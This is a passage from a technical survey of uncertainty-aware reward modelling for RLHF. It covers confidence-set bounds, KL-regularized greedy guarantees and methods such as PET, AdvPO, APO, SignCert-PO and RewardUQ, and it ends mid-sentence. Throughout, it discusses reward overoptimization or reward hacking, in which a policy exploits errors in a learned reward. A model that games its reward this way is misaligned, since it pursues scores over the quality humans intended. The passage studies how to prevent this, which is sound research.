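The coverage of π̂ never enters the bound. If the comparisons have hardly tested π̂, its penalty is large, and it can win only by having a high value even under the worst head in the set. For the greedy rule, the same kind of argument gives

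value(π*) − value(π̂) ≤ ρ ‖m(π*) − m(π̂)‖_S⁻¹,

which depends on whichever policy the search happens to find. After an upset in the four-response problem, m(π*) − m(π̂) is a4 − a1 = (−1, 0, 0), with norm √n.

The proof works for any policy in place of π*. If the data covers the best policy poorly but a good one well, the chosen policy will do nearly as well as the good one. However, the first inequality requires w* to be in the confidence set. If the model is misspecified, there is no w*, and a policy's score can exceed its true value even when the set is very narrow.

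Zhou and colleagues restate the guarantee in terms of a relative condition number κ. For each head, they divide the mean squared reward gap between the target's response and a reference response by the mean squared gap between two responses from the model that generated the data, and κ is the largest such ratio over all heads. Their bound is 2√3 ρ √(dκ). The factor √d appears to be avoidable, because the square of an average gap is at most the average squared gap, which bounds the squared norm by κ directly, up to the same constant.

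### The matching lower bound

Theorem 3.10 shows that no other method can do much better in general. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which ‖Σ_D^(−1/2) m(π*)‖ is at most Λ, so Λ measures how poorly the data may cover the best policy. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², some feature map makes every method lose at least

c Λ √(d/n)

on at least one of these problems, where c is a constant. With λ = 0 and v = 0, the upper bound is 2ρΛ, which has the same dependence on Λ, d and n. The upper bound also contains 1/γ, so the two match up to a constant only when the range of rewards is fixed.

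The hard problems have d/3 prompts with three responses each. One response is a baseline with a zero embedding, and the other two have their own indicator features. For each prompt, the data contains many comparisons between one of these two and the baseline, but only about 6n/(dΛ²) between the other and the baseline. The rarely compared response is either better or worse than the often-compared one by Δ, independently for each prompt. Detecting a difference of size Δ takes about 1/Δ² comparisons. When Δ is about Λ√(d/n), any method is therefore close to guessing and loses a constant fraction of Δ on average.

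### The reference vector decides what counts as safe

The reference vector v keeps features that all responses share out of the penalty. In the earlier example with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first response's norm without v is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and about 100 at λ = 0.0001. With v = (1, 0), the norm is at most 1 for any λ. Zhou and colleagues use the average embedding of a reference policy as v.

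Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting v does not change the induced policy. This is true of the greedy rule, because v shifts all estimates equally, but not of the pessimistic rule, because v changes some penalties more than others. Zhu and colleagues also suggest choosing the most common embedding in the data as v. In their own four-response problem, that is the embedding of a2, (1, 0, 0), which appears in all n comparisons. With this v, a2 has no penalty, a1 has a small one, and a3 and a4 have penalties of about 17.9. The pessimistic rule then picks a1 or a2 every time, even when a3 won its comparison, and loses at least 1.0, which is worse than greedy choice.

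The proof of Theorem 3.2 explains this behaviour. If v is the average embedding of an available policy, this reference policy scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference policy whenever w* is in the confidence set. Under that condition, setting v = 0, the embedding of a3, ensures that the rule does no worse than a3. The guarantee is useless with a2 as the reference because a2 is the worst response.

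Only one comparison links a1 and a2 to a3 and a4, so the data provides little evidence about which pair is better, and v determines which pair the pessimistic rule picks. If the true head were (1, 0.1, −1.1), a1 would be the best response, and the greedy rule would pick it about 73% of the time. The pessimistic rule with v = 0 would pick a3 or a4 every time and lose at least 1.0. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) cites a similar, general result by Xiao and others that greedy and pessimistic rules have equally good worst-case rates over all bandit problems with fixed data. Pessimism has an advantage when the data covers a good policy relative to v, but a developer cannot confirm that it does without knowing which policies are good.

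In practice, a natural reference is the model's typical output before reward training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar reference, centring a covariance-based penalty on the mean embedding of the supervised model's responses.

### Greedy choice with a KL penalty

Zhu and colleagues measure a policy by its average reward alone. In practice, developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before RLHF. The objective becomes

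average reward − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses from π, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a penalty already provides some pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data covers. Wu and colleagues go further and prove that, with this objective, greedy estimates are enough.

They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function belongs to a known finite class of N functions. Their method fits the reward r̂ by maximum likelihood and returns the policy that would be optimal if r̂ were correct, which is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(η r̂(x, y)). It subtracts nothing for uncertainty. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, their Theorem 4 guarantees a loss of at most ε in the penalised objective, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

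n ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) C log(N/δ) / ε.

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over prompts and pairs of responses, of the probability that π₀ produces the pair to the frequency of that pair in the data. It equals 1 if both responses in every comparison are independent samples from π₀. The loss shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n in Theorem 3.2.

The rate is faster because the penalised objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the reward lowers the chosen policy's objective value by only about η times the square of that error. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the choice from one response to another. The penalty also keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within a factor of e^η of those of π₀, so data that covers π₀ covers all the candidates.

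This theorem does not apply to the four-response problem because that problem's objective has no KL penalty. The more important difference is coverage, since the data never includes a4 and C is therefore infinite for any π₀ that can produce it. The greedy rule still fails here when the penalty is added. With a uniform π₀, η = 1 and large n, an upset makes the greedy policy put about 80% of its probability on a1 and a2, compared with 27% for the optimal policy. The greedy policy then loses about 0.60 in the penalised objective, and upsets remain as frequent as before.

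Pessimism has its own problem with this objective, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every response π₀ can produce. On the same data, the closed-form penalty of 17.9 removes a1 and a2 almost completely, which results in a loss of about 0.31. If the confidence set includes the cap on the head's length, the loss is only about 0.02.

The guarantee for greedy choice becomes very weak as the KL penalty weakens. The factor 6η e^(2η+1) is about 120 at η = 1, 1.8 million at η = 5 and 79 billion at η = 10. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential is necessary. Their simulations do not test this, because they use only η = 1 and compare greedy choice with optimistic exploration while new labels keep arriving. In those simulations, greedy choice had slightly higher regret but a similar rate.

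Later work on pessimism replaces the exponential with a measure of coverage. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a pessimistic rule for a finite set of prompts and responses, using observed rewards instead of comparisons. The rule's loss is of order η K C*/n, where K is the number of prompt-response pairs and C* is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a response to π₀'s. When the KL penalty is weak relative to the amount of data, the rate returns to √(K C*/n). The paper also proves lower bounds that match both rates up to logarithmic factors.

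However, C* can itself be as large as e^η, as *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) points out. Pessimism therefore removes the exponential only when the reference policy already produces good responses fairly often.

Liu shows that greedy choice can fail. In his example, a learner chooses once among a number of responses that grows in proportion to n. The data come from the reference policy and cover the optimal policy well. If the KL penalty is weak enough, the greedy rule loses a constant fraction of the largest possible reward, while a pessimistic rule does not. The failure can persist until n is exponential in the reward range divided by the weight on the KL penalty, so greedy choice cannot avoid some exponential dependence. The example uses observed rewards, so it does not establish whether the same failure occurs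 with Bradley-Terry comparisons. For problems with several steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) also finds that pessimism removes an explicit exponential factor from the upper bound.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

The ellipsoid needs a fixed embedding and a d-by-d covariance matrix. When the whole network is trainable, neither the closed form nor Lemma 3.1 applies. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead build pessimism into the reward model by adversarial training. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and looks for a reward function r that minimises

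[value of π_r under r − value of the reference policy under r] + β × (log-loss on the comparisons),

where π_r samples several responses and returns the one that r ranks highest. At each step, PET lowers the reward of these winning responses relative to reference responses. The log-loss stops the model from lowering rewards that the human labels support. Responses that score highly without support from the labels lose their advantage.

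For a linear head, this procedure is closely related to the ellipsoid. Fix a policy whose average embedding differs from the reference by u, and use the average loss, which is roughly quadratic near the MLE with Hessian H. Minimising over heads then gives

ŵ · u − uᵀH⁻¹u / (2β).

The penalty is therefore proportional to the square of the confidence width, computed from the Hessian instead of the comparison covariance. β replaces the radius, so a developer can tune the amount of pessimism without computing a radius, but a given β is not guaranteed to make the estimate a lower bound.

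Xu and colleagues prove that, for a suitable β, the resulting policy falls short of any policy of the same sampling type that the data covers by at most order 1/√n. This assumes that the true reward lies in the model class and that the optimisation finds the exact solution. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R now bounds the size of every reward, so it loosens quickly as R grows.

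Their experiments used the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1b to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model compared each summary with a human-written one. The best of 64 samples won 39.2% of these comparisons when ranked by the PET reward and 32.0% when ranked by the ordinary reward. With 128 samples, PET's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points.

They also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

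| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward destroyed the policy, while training on the PET reward worked well. The PET policy's KL divergence from the reference was 114, compared with about 10 for the two policies trained with a penalty, so distance from the reference is a poor measure of whether a policy is bad. But the best PET result was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so on this task PET mainly replaced the penalty without improving much on it. These experiments trained whole networks, so they do not show how well the method works with a linear head on frozen embeddings.

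On larger models, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that an LLM judge preferred policies trained with adversarially trained reward models to those trained with the base reward model. The preferred policies also tended to stay closer to the reference.

A developer can also keep a probability distribution over each response's reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the pessimistic reward −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where β is now the weight on the KL penalty. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β), which again subtracts a squared width. If the errors of 0.2 and 0.9 in the two-candidate example are treated as standard deviations, the pessimistic rewards at β = 1 are 0.98 for A and 0.995 for B, so B wins. At β = 0.5 they are 0.96 and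 0.59, so A wins.

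## Confidence widths computed from real reward-model embeddings

The penalty in the pessimistic estimator depends on the network only through its embeddings, so a developer can compute it for any reward model that ends in a linear layer. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) did this for a seven-billion-parameter language model in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They wanted to prevent overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the estimated reward while the true quality of the responses falls. Earlier methods trained several reward models and penalised responses on which the models disagreed. Their method, AdvPO, needs only one reward model and its last-layer embeddings.

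### Widths from the last layer

Zhang and colleagues train the whole reward model first, including the backbone, and then treat its last layer as fixed features. The width for a response is

U(x, y) = b √( phi(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ phi(x, y) ), with M = λI + Σ phi phiᵀ.

The sum runs over both responses in every training pair, and b is the radius of the confidence set. Once M⁻¹ is in memory, computing a width takes about d² multiplications, or 17 million for LLaMA-7B, which is negligible compared with running the network.

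Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 bounds the error in a response's reward by U(x, y) plus a constant. It assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes the output on another, is positive definite. Under these assumptions, the true reward is a linear function of the embedding plus a remainder, which comes from the backbone's weights. The constant is an upper limit on the remainder. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response, but the remainder itself can be large for one response and zero for another, and more comparisons do not shrink it. A small U therefore means a small error only if the remainder is small too, and they do not estimate its size.

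The widths were tested on two datasets. Anthropic HH contains 170,000 dialogues with human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. A 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and labelled the pairs. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was then trained on these labels, with 30% of them flipped at random. PPO ran against the smaller model for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty. The average width grew as the two models' rewards drifted apart. On TL;DR, an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less well than the widths did.

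This correlation alone is weak evidence, because almost any measure of distance from the starting policy would also grow during training. The TL;DR results between steps 100 and 500 are more convincing. The two rewards still agreed during those steps, and the width stayed low while a rival measure based on Gaussian processes rose sharply. However, the test mostly compares different stages of training, so it does not establish that the widths identify the overrated responses within a single stage.

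### Directions that the comparisons never test

M sums over individual embeddings, but a label gives information only about the difference between two embeddings. Suppose that in each of 10,000 training pairs, one response has the embedding (1, 1) and the other has (1, −1). Suppose also that a first feature of 1 means the text is in English. With λ = 1, M is 20,001 times the identity matrix, so a unit change along either feature has a width of 0.007b.

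The difference vectors are all (0, 2) or (0, −2). If these vectors replace the single embeddings, M becomes diag(1, 40,001) and the widths become b for the first feature and 0.005b for the second. The labels contain no information about the first weight, yet AdvPO's width for it is about 141 times smaller than the width from difference vectors. If the policy switches to French and French text has a first feature of −1, AdvPO hardly penalises the switch.

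The error is in the proof of Theorem 3.1, where Zhang and colleagues use an inequality from bandit problems in which each observation depends on one feature vector. With pairs, the two responses' contributions to the gradient combine into a multiple of the difference between their feature vectors. Two heads that differ only in the first weight then have the same gradient but are far apart in the norm of M, which contradicts the inequality.

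With the same b and λ, this mistake can make AdvPO's width at most 41% larger than the width from difference vectors, but it can also make it smaller by any factor. The 41% limit holds because, for any difference vector z between embeddings e and e′, the matrix zzᵀ is at most 2(eeᵀ + e′e′ᵀ). How much smaller AdvPO's width is on real embeddings depends on how much the two responses in a pair have in common, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

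### One worst-case head for the whole policy

AdvPO trains the policy against the least favourable head in the confidence set. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses. The objective is

max over π, min over w with ‖w − ŵ‖_M ≤ b, of w · g − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the weight on the KL penalty. The inner problem has a closed form. Writing ‖g‖_M⁻¹ for √(gᵀM⁻¹g), the worst head is

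w = ŵ − b M⁻¹g / ‖g‖_M⁻¹,

and it gives the policy the value ŵ · g − b‖g‖_M⁻¹. This is the pessimistic estimator's score with the reference responses' average embedding as v, except that M replaces the comparison matrix. In training, PPO scores every response with the current worst head. A response loses reward if its embedding points the way the policy has drifted, as measured by M⁻¹, and gains reward if it points the other way.

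Like the pessimistic estimator's policy-level penalty, AdvPO's penalty is milder than subtracting U from each response's reward. Suppose M is the identity, b = 1, and the policy's responses differ from the reference by (3, 4) on half the prompts and by (3, −4) on the other half. Penalizing each response separately gives an average penalty of 5, while AdvPO's penalty is 3. The separate penalties are larger because they treat the second weight as too high for one half of the responses and too low for the other, which is impossible for a single head. Choosing a smaller b for the separate penalties would not reproduce AdvPO's penalty, because the ratio between the two varies from policy to policy.

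Zhang and colleagues then trained on the original human labels and compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts from HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped. Three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it rated the pair a tie.

| AdvPO against | HH: win / tie / loss (%) | TL;DR: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
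| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same widths, one penalty per response | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA reward models | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

The third row supports the argument for penalising the mean. The second row isolates the effect of pessimism, since both methods subtract the reference responses' reward. On TL;DR, the pessimistic method leads ordinary PPO by 57 points, but it leads PPO with the reference reward subtracted by only 16. If these last two methods were equally good, a gap of 16 points or more would arise about one time in ten. With a fixed head, subtracting the reference reward does not change which policy is best, so its apparent benefit to PPO probably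 comes from steadier training.

Zhang and colleagues also used different stopping rules for PPO and AdvPO. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. For AdvPO, they kept one with a high reward and a confidence width that was not steadily increasing. Some of AdvPO's lead could therefore come from stopping earlier.

They also tuned b by hand, trying 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b². In these units, the main term of Zhu, Jiao and Jordan's bound is √d/γ, which is at least 256 for 4,096 features, so b² would have to be at least about 65,000 to match it. The largest value they tried gives b ≈ 3.9, which, with difference vectors and evenly split labels, would be roughly a classical 95% interval for one direction chosen in advance. That interval carries no guarantee for a policy chosen by searching over all directions.

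### Requesting labels where the width is largest

A large width also marks a comparison that would teach the head a lot. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, turn this into a rule for collecting data. In each round, their method, APO, chooses the prompt x and the responses y and y′ with the largest

√( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ), where z = phi(x, y) − phi(x, y′) and H = λI + Σ p_s(1 − p_s) z_s z_sᵀ.

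The sum runs over the comparisons made so far, and p_s is the current head's predicted probability for comparison s. APO therefore measures uncertainty with difference vectors, as the theory requires.

For large experiments, Das and colleagues leave out the factors p_s(1 − p_s), so each new comparison adds zzᵀ to the matrix. Labelling a pair then reduces its squared width from s to s/(1 + s). A width of 3 drops to 0.95, while a width of 0.1 drops only to 0.0995. The practical version requests labels for a batch of the widest pairs before updating the matrix, so one batch can contain several nearly identical pairs.

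Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, N prompts have two responses each. The difference vector is (1, 0) for every prompt but one, and (−½, √3/2) for that one. The true head ranks the first response higher by the same margin for every prompt. With N = 1,000 and ten random comparisons, there is at least a 98% chance that the sample omits the odd prompt and every label is correct. The learner then fits a head along the first feature and ranks the odd prompt's responses in the wrong order.

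The loss on that prompt is 6.9, but the average over all 1,000 prompts is 0.007. The failure looks serious because Das and colleagues measure a policy by its worst prompt. APO would select the odd prompt by its second query, because that prompt has the largest width after the first comparison along (1, 0). Das and colleagues' upper bound on APO's worst-prompt loss after T comparisons is of order d/√(γT), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the cap on the head's length.

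In a first experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews from IMDb, and a sentiment classifier labeled the more positive continuation in every pair as preferred. A reward model trained on 250 pairs that APO selected from a pool of 5,000 was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs from the same pool. Das and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, and the one based on 500 APO-selected pairs beat the one based on 2,000 random pairs 60% of the time.

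The second experiment used Gemma-2b on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic HH, with a Mistral-7B reward model supplying the true rewards. With 2,000 comparisons each, APO again won 60% of the time against random selection. However, Das and colleagues built the pool of 8,000 pairs to make selection matter, including 4,500 pairs whose responses differed in reward by less than 1. Both experiments compare APO only with random selection, so they don't show how much of the gain another selection rule would achieve.

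### How far the head must move to reverse an update

AdvPO needs the reward model's training data to compute M, and developers who download a reward model often do not have that data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, which does not need it. SignCert-PO applies to training algorithms that sample K responses to each prompt and compute each response's advantage A_j by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

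Changing the head from w to w + δ changes the advantage by δ · (phi_j − m), where phi_j is the response's embedding and m is the group's mean embedding. The shortest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖phi_j − m‖₂.

Suppose response A has an advantage of 0.5 and lies 10 units from the group mean, and response B has an advantage of 0.3 and lies 2 units from it. The radii are 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, so the sign of B's advantage is harder to reverse even though that advantage is smaller.

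SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst value among heads within a distance ε of w. With ε = 0.1, A's advantage drops from 0.5 to −0.5 and B's from 0.3 to 0.1, so training makes A less likely. In each batch, the method sets ε so that a chosen share of responses (between 10% and 50% in the experiments) has a radius below ε. It therefore reverses the update for that share however good the reward model is.

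The set of heads within ε of w is a ball, whereas the confidence set is an ellipsoid that extends further in poorly tested directions. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5 and lie one unit from the group mean, so the radius Δ_j is 0.5 for both. The head's standard error is 0.01 along the first response's direction from the mean and 1 along the second's. With a normal distribution over heads, the chance that the advantage has the wrong sign is practically zero for the first response and 31% for the second.

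Ono and colleagues derive this ellipsoidal version in an appendix and note that it needs the training data. The ball does not account for coverage, so Δ_j measures how sensitive the update is to the head, not how likely the head is to be wrong.

Ono and colleagues also object that a single worst-case head, as in AdvPO, gives every response the same penalty whether or not its ranking is reliable. This is too strong, because the worst-case head changes the reward along one direction by an amount that depends on each response's embedding, as in the formula for their toy experiment. The valid part of the objection is that AdvPO ignores a response's uncertainty in all other directions.

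Their experiments trained the full reward model, although the formula for Δ_j holds the features fixed. To check whether this mismatch matters, they added random noise to all of the reward model's weights. Responses with a larger Δ_j kept their sign more often (rank correlation 0.72). They then trained policies on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A stronger model, either the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano, judged each response against a reference response.

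| Task and model | Ordinary training: win rate (%) | AdvPO (%) | SignCert-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a method that keeps the policy close to familiar responses reached 78.3%. Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO, so its figures come from their own implementation. They tuned every method on the evaluation prompts using the stronger model's verdicts, which a developer without such a judge could not do.

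Little of the gain with Pythia 1B came from the embeddings. When Ono and colleagues weighted responses only by the size of their advantage, ignoring the distance from the group mean, the win rate was 54.3%. This simpler rule accounts for 33 of the 39 points that SignCert-PO gained over ordinary training. Stopping ordinary training early would also have helped, because its win rate reached 55.8% before it fell.

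SignCert-PO did not always help. With a very small KL penalty, its policy collapsed, as the ordinary one did. With a reward model trained on 2.3 million pairs, ordinary training won 64% of comparisons, and SignCert-PO won 43% to 56%, depending on the chosen share. Ono and colleagues attribute the decline at this data size to the reward model overfitting.

### Separate intervals for the two responses

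*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares several ways of attaching an interval to a reward. One of them is a Bayesian linear head on a frozen backbone. It starts from a normal prior on w with mean zero and covariance I/λ, and updates it with the comparisons. The exact posterior has no simple form. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting head, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix that APO uses. A response then has the interval

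w · phi(x, y) ± β √( phi(x, y)ᵀ H⁻¹ phi(x, y) ),

where β now scales the interval. To bound the probability that y beats y′, *RewardUQ* takes the top of one response's interval and the bottom of the other's, so the two widths add up.

Adding the widths of two responses can greatly overstate the uncertainty about their comparison. Take β = 1, H⁻¹ = 0.01 I, and responses with embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Each single width is 0.1 × √101, or about 1.0, and their sum is about 2.0. The difference vector is (0, 2), whose width is only 0.2. If both responses have the same estimated reward, the separate intervals give a probability between 12% and 88% that the first one wins, while the correct interval for the difference gives 45% to 55%. Most of each single width comes from uncertainty in the weight on the first feature, and an error in that weight shifts both rewards equally.

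The problem is worse when H contains only difference vectors, as it does here, because the data never reduces the uncertainty about a feature that depends only on the prompt. That uncertainty can dominate both single widths. The separate intervals combined are always at least as wide as the interval for the difference, so they are conservative, while AdvPO's matrix tends to understate the uncertainty.

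*RewardUQ* addresses a version of this problem for ensembles. Each member can add its own constant to all rewards without affecting the loss, which inflates the disagreement between members. The ensembles therefore have an extra penalty that keeps rewards near zero. The linear head's only such correction is its prior. The simplest remedy for pairs would be to compute the width of phi(x, y) − phi(x, y′) directly.

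Two other choices make the linear head's widths hard to interpret. *RewardUQ* follows Das and colleagues in leaving out the factors p(1 − p) to save computation. These factors are at most ¼, so leaving them out at least halves the widths in well-tested directions. *RewardUQ* also sets β = 0.5, which halves them again.

The printed formulas also use different prior strengths for the fit and the width. The fit adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss, but H adds λI to a sum over all n pairs. To match the fit, H would need nλI. With 62,000 pairs and λ = 0.01, the coefficient of I would be 620 instead of 0.01, and the width of a unit change in an untested direction would be 0.04 instead of 10.

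### Calibration, accuracy and the choice of backbone

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian linear head with three other methods. The first trains 20 small nonlinear heads on frozen embeddings, and the second trains eight LoRA adapters. The third fine-tunes the language model with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward head, and measures how much the implied rewards vary when random features are switched off. The training pairs come from UltraFeedback (62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and the test is RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs with known preferences.

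The backbones were generic Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout methods ran only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. With a the accuracy, C the share of all pairs that are confident and correct, and F the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

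C / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − F / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

A method with 80% accuracy, C = 0.40 and F = 0.02 scores 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42. Since confidence depends on separate intervals, the score can penalise a linear head for uncertainty about the prompt-only part of the reward.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but scored lower than the 20-head ensemble on UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone mattered more. Both frozen-backbone methods did well on the Skywork models, whose features had been tuned on preferences before freezing. On generic Qwen3 models, they scored lower than the LoRA and dropout methods, which can change the features during training.

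Calibration differed less. *RewardUQ* measures two calibration errors: the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and how far, on average, observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. For Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B trained on UltraFeedback, the first error was below 0.1 and the second below 0.01 for all methods. Across all settings, they typically stayed below 0.10 and 0.04, although the second rose sharply for the 20-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter model.

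The small error for the bounds is weak evidence that the widths are useful, because the error counts only violations, and an interval from 0 to 1 would have none. Adding the two responses' widths makes violations even rarer.

*RewardUQ* also omits reinforcement-learning tests, in order to study the intervals without the complications of policy training. RewardBench consists of fixed pairs, whereas policy training favours responses that the head overrates. Good calibration on the benchmark therefore does not establish that the widths would prevent overoptimisation.

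Good calibration also does not imply good features. On Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, both generic backbones, the frozen heads ranked behind the methods that adapt the network. For the smaller model, the predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5. A head that cannot distinguish most responses can be well calibrated by predicting probabilities near 0.5, and more comparisons would then narrow its confidence set without making it much more accurate.

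## A preference that no linear head on the given features can express

The bounds so far assume that some head on the given features reproduces the true reward differences. If none does, more comparisons still shrink the confidence set, but around a head that gets some of those differences wrong. A case with two features is small enough to work out in full.

### Prompt type and response length

Suppose prompts of type t = +1 ask for a thorough answer and prompts of type t = −1 ask for a brief one. Each prompt has a long response (l = +1) and a short one (l = −1). The true reward is t·l, which is 1 for an answer of the requested length and −1 otherwise. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the embedding is (t, l).

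The prompt type cancels, so the long embedding minus the short one is (0, 2) on every prompt. Only the head's weight on length, a, affects the comparison, so the head gives the long response an advantage of 2a regardless of prompt type. The true advantage is 2 on thorough prompts, which requires a = 1, and −2 on brief prompts, which requires a = −1.

Let 75% of the prompts be of type +1. The long response then wins 0.75 × 0.881 + 0.25 × 0.119 = 69.0% of comparisons. All comparisons have the same difference vector up to sign, so the MLE matches this rate and tends to a = ½ log(0.690/0.310), or about 0.40.

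| Prompt type | Share of prompts | True chance that long wins | Predicted chance | Reward lost by choosing long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (thorough) | 75% | 88% | 69% | 0 |
| −1 (brief) | 25% | 12% | 69% | 2 |

The greedy rule always picks the long response and loses 0.5 on average. No head does better, because each head favours one length on all prompts. In a small sample the estimate of *a* may be negative, and the rule then always picks the short response and loses 1.5.

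The embedding contains the information needed, since t and l together determine the reward. A linear head still can't express the reward because it can only take a weighted sum of t and l, whereas a nonlinear head could multiply them.

### A narrow interval around the wrong weight

For prompts drawn at random, the standard error of a is about 1.08/√n.

| Comparisons | Typical 95% interval for a | Average reward lost |
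|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 to 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 to 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.399 to 0.403 | 0.5 |

Even the widest of these intervals excludes both 1 and −1, each of which would be right for some prompts. An overall calibration check would not reveal the problem either, because the head predicts that the long response wins 69% of the time, which matches the actual rate. The error appears only when someone separates the prompts by type.

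Pessimism does not help, because the comparisons already cover length as well as possible. With C = 1, δ = 0.05 and a largest allowed gap of 2, the radius from the estimation bound is about 21.3/√n, or 0.021 for a million comparisons. Relative to a policy that picks each length half the time, always choosing long has an estimated advantage of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.01, for a score of 0.39. The optimal policy, which matches length to the request, scores only 0.195, so the pessimistic rule prefers always choosing long. If the model were well specified, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan's guarantee for this rule would limit the loss to about 0.011, but the actual loss is 0.5.

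The optimal policy scores poorly because a linear head evaluates a policy only by its average embedding. The optimal policy chooses the long response on 75% of prompts. A policy that chooses it with 75% probability regardless of the request has the same average embedding, and so the same estimated value. The optimal policy's true value is 1, and the other policy's is 0.25.

In this example the pessimistic rule still beats its reference, whose true value is 0, but this depends on the mix of prompts staying the same. If only 25% of the prompts after deployment are of type +1, the true value of always choosing long is −0.5, while its score remains 0.39.

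### Adding the missing product

With a third feature t·l, the head (0, 0, 1) reproduces the reward exactly. The difference vectors become (0, 2, 2) on thorough prompts and (0, 2, −2) on brief ones, and the estimation bound applies again. With 1,000 comparisons, the estimated advantage of the long response on brief prompts would be about −2, give or take 0.4, which is far enough below zero for the learned head to choose the short one.

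The comparisons must also cover the new feature. If every training prompt were of type +1, all difference vectors would be (0, 2, 2), and the data would determine only the sum of the last two weights. The head with the smallest norm that fits the data would then be (0, 0.5, 0.5), which gives both responses to a brief prompt the same reward. The confidence set would be wide in the relevant direction, so the pessimistic estimator could at least reflect the uncertainty.

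A language model's embedding is less restricted than (t, l), because the network reads the prompt and the response together and can compute products of this kind internally. Whether the frozen features include the ones that matter for human preferences has to be tested empirically, because the number of features alone does not determine it.

### Which head the MLE converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the limit in general. They show that the expected Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus the average, over the compared pairs, of

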